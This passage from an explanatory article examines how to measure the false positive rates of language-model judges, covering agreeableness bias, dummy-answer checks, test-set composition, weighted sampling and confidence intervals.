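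Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but also more than 75 percent of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. It is easy to miss because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. The table shows how this imbalance affects accuracy, using 96 and 75 percent as the typical judge's acceptance rates.

| | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepting everything |
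|---|---|---|---|
| Valid feedback accepted | 96% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Invalid feedback accepted | 75% | 46.5% | 100% |
| Gap | 21 points | 37 points | 0 points |
| Accuracy | 91% | 82% | 92.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback, but its accuracy was well below the typical judge's, and both were less accurate than a rule that accepts everything. Someone who picked the most accurate judge on this data would get one of the worst at catching mistakes.

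Adding more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback, and letting any four judges veto an item raised that to 30.9 percent. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges.

The prompt in this study was long, with step-by-step instructions and a complete worked example, so such guidance doesn't prevent over-acceptance. Jain and colleagues didn't try a short prompt, which might have done better or worse. The judges had no trusted reference answer, and most were large commercial models from 2024 and 2025. The ten newer reasoning models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested had a reference answer and made few errors, though most of those errors were also false positives. A judge that can compare an output with a doctor's diagnosis has an easier task than one that must find a flaw unaided.

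The closest evidence on matching against a reference comes from Ravikumar (2026), *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* Language models recommended films, businesses and toys, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided whether each title matched one of eight catalog entries. Ravikumar checked 201 of its verdicts by hand. The judge and its task stayed the same, but its error rate was 2.3 percent for films, 7.5 percent for businesses and 21.8 percent for toys. Film titles are well known and fairly distinctive, while toy listings are long, obscure strings that can differ in small details.

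Across all three catalogs, the judge accepted 8 of about 72 wrong matches and rejected 16 of about 129 correct ones. A common word-matching rule did far worse, accepting 27 of the 41 wrong matches among the toys.

These studies compare subjects and catalogs, so they show that a judge's error rates don't carry over from one kind of data to another. They don't directly compare a curated test with later use, and none of the judges is known to be a small model. Small judges may vary more because they depend more on surface wording, but this is a guess.

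### Answers that no benchmark contains

A test set can also leave out errors other than near misses. Thakur and colleagues gave their judges four kinds of dummy answers to the trivia questions. One was a reference answer copied word for word, which was always correct. The other three were "Yes", "Sure" and the question repeated, which were always wrong.

The judges did well when an answer only repeated the question, but some accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as correct. Llama-2 70B notably did so, although its Scott's pi on ordinary answers was higher than Mistral 7B's. Ordinary answers to trivia questions name a person or a place, so a judge's score on them doesn't show whether it would accept "Yes" or "Sure". Some judges also rejected answers copied from the reference.

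Thakur and colleagues suggest that when an answer has nothing to do with the question, a judge may fail to identify which answer to mark. It might then mark one of the reference answers instead and label it correct. They didn't test this explanation.

This check is worth copying because the right verdicts are known in advance, so it needs no human marking. The hotel from earlier could give its judge the technician's own note as the second description, then replace it in turn with "yes", an empty line, and a note about a different fault in a different room. Real systems sometimes produce such outputs, for example when a model fails to find anything and returns a stock phrase.

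### When the test is harder than real life

A test set made up mostly of near misses can instead overstate the false positive rate. For the judge from the first example, a test with 80 percent near misses gives a false positive rate of 40.4 percent. If only 10 percent of the real errors are near misses, the true rate is 6.8 percent, and a team with a 10 percent limit would have rejected a usable prompt.

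Medical tests have this problem too. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that a test first evaluated only on patients with symptoms will give more false positives when it is used to screen healthy people.

The greater danger may be that a hard test encourages people to make the prompt too strict. Suppose a new rule cuts the share of near misses the judge accepts from 50 to 25 percent, but raises the share of correct outputs it rejects from 5 to 12 percent. The judge grades 1,000 outputs, 800 correct and 200 wrong. If 160 of the wrong ones are near misses, the rule prevents 40 false positives and adds 56 false negatives, which could be worthwhile for a hospital. If only 20 are near misses, it prevents 5 false positives and still adds 56 false negatives.

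A hard test set is still useful if it gives a separate false positive rate for each kind of error. Someone can then estimate the mix of errors from a sample of real outputs and combine it with those rates, using the formula at the start of this section. A test set with a hundred near misses gives a much more precise false positive rate for near misses than a small real sample, which contains only a handful. But near misses that people write may differ from those that a model produces, so the result needs checking against real errors.

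### Choosing a prompt on real outputs

The safest way to choose a prompt is to test it on a random, human-marked sample of the outputs that the judge will see. A sample chosen by the system under test can hide that system's mistakes. In a first round of marking, Ravikumar let the word-matching program under test choose which catalog entries the human marker saw. The marker never saw the correct entries that the program had missed, so the program appeared to find 100 percent of the correct matches in the catalog where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded those labels and started again. The marker should also not see the judge's verdict, which could sway them.

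Wrong outputs take the most work to collect. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, someone has to mark about 500 outputs to find 50 wrong ones. Marking only the outputs that the judge rejected would take less work, and most of the wrong ones should be there, but that sample contains no false positives because those are wrong outputs that the judge accepted.

A method that takes less marking is to mark accepted and rejected outputs at different rates and then weight the results, as Einhauser and colleagues did with their blood samples. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs. A person marks all 100 rejected outputs and finds 60 wrong, then marks a random 300 of the accepted ones and finds 15 wrong. Each of those 15 represents three accepted outputs, so the estimated false positive rate is 45 / (45 + 60), or 43 percent. Without the weights, the estimate would be 15 / 75, or 20 percent.

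Even 50 wrong outputs give only a rough estimate of a judge's false positive rate. The table shows 95 percent Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula.

| Share of wrong outputs accepted | Interval with 50 wrong outputs | Interval with 200 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 7% | 0% to 2% |
| 10% | 4% to 21% | 7% to 15% |
| 20% | 11% to 33% | 15% to 26% |
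| 40% | 28% to 54% | 33% to 47% |

A judge that accepts 10 of 50 wrong outputs in a test could have a true false positive rate anywhere from one in nine to one in three. In Fiedler's results, Mistral Large's false positive rate on Gemma 3 12B's biology answers was measured on about 46 wrong solutions, and its interval runs from 51 to 79 percent. Ravikumar had only three wrong matches for films, and when he applied Rogan and Gladen's correction, the error rates for three of the four models fell below zero.

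If two prompts judge the same outputs, comparing them takes fewer outputs than measuring either one's false positive rate precisely. Suppose prompt A accepts 20 of 50 wrong outputs and prompt B accepts 12. The confidence intervals for their false positive rates overlap (28 to 54 percent and 14 to 37 percent). But if A accepted ten outputs that B rejected, and B accepted two that A rejected, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4 percent of the time between prompts with the same false positive rate.

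Testing many prompts on the same sample and picking the best also tends to make its false positive rate look too low. Suppose ten prompts all have a true false positive rate of 20 percent and make their mistakes independently. If each is tested on 50 wrong outputs, the lowest measured rate among the ten will be about 12 percent on average. The remedy is to set aside part of the marked sample before any testing and use it once, on the winning prompt only. The rate measured on that part is the one to report, along with its interval and the false negative rate.

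The test has to be repeated for each judge model, because a prompt that makes one model stricter can leave another unchanged. Fiedler also advises measuring the rates separately for each model being judged. A new version of the model that writes the outputs is a good reason to mark a fresh sample. If the new version stops making obvious mistakes, a larger share of its remaining errors will be near misses, and the judge's false positive rate can rise even though the judge hasn't changed.
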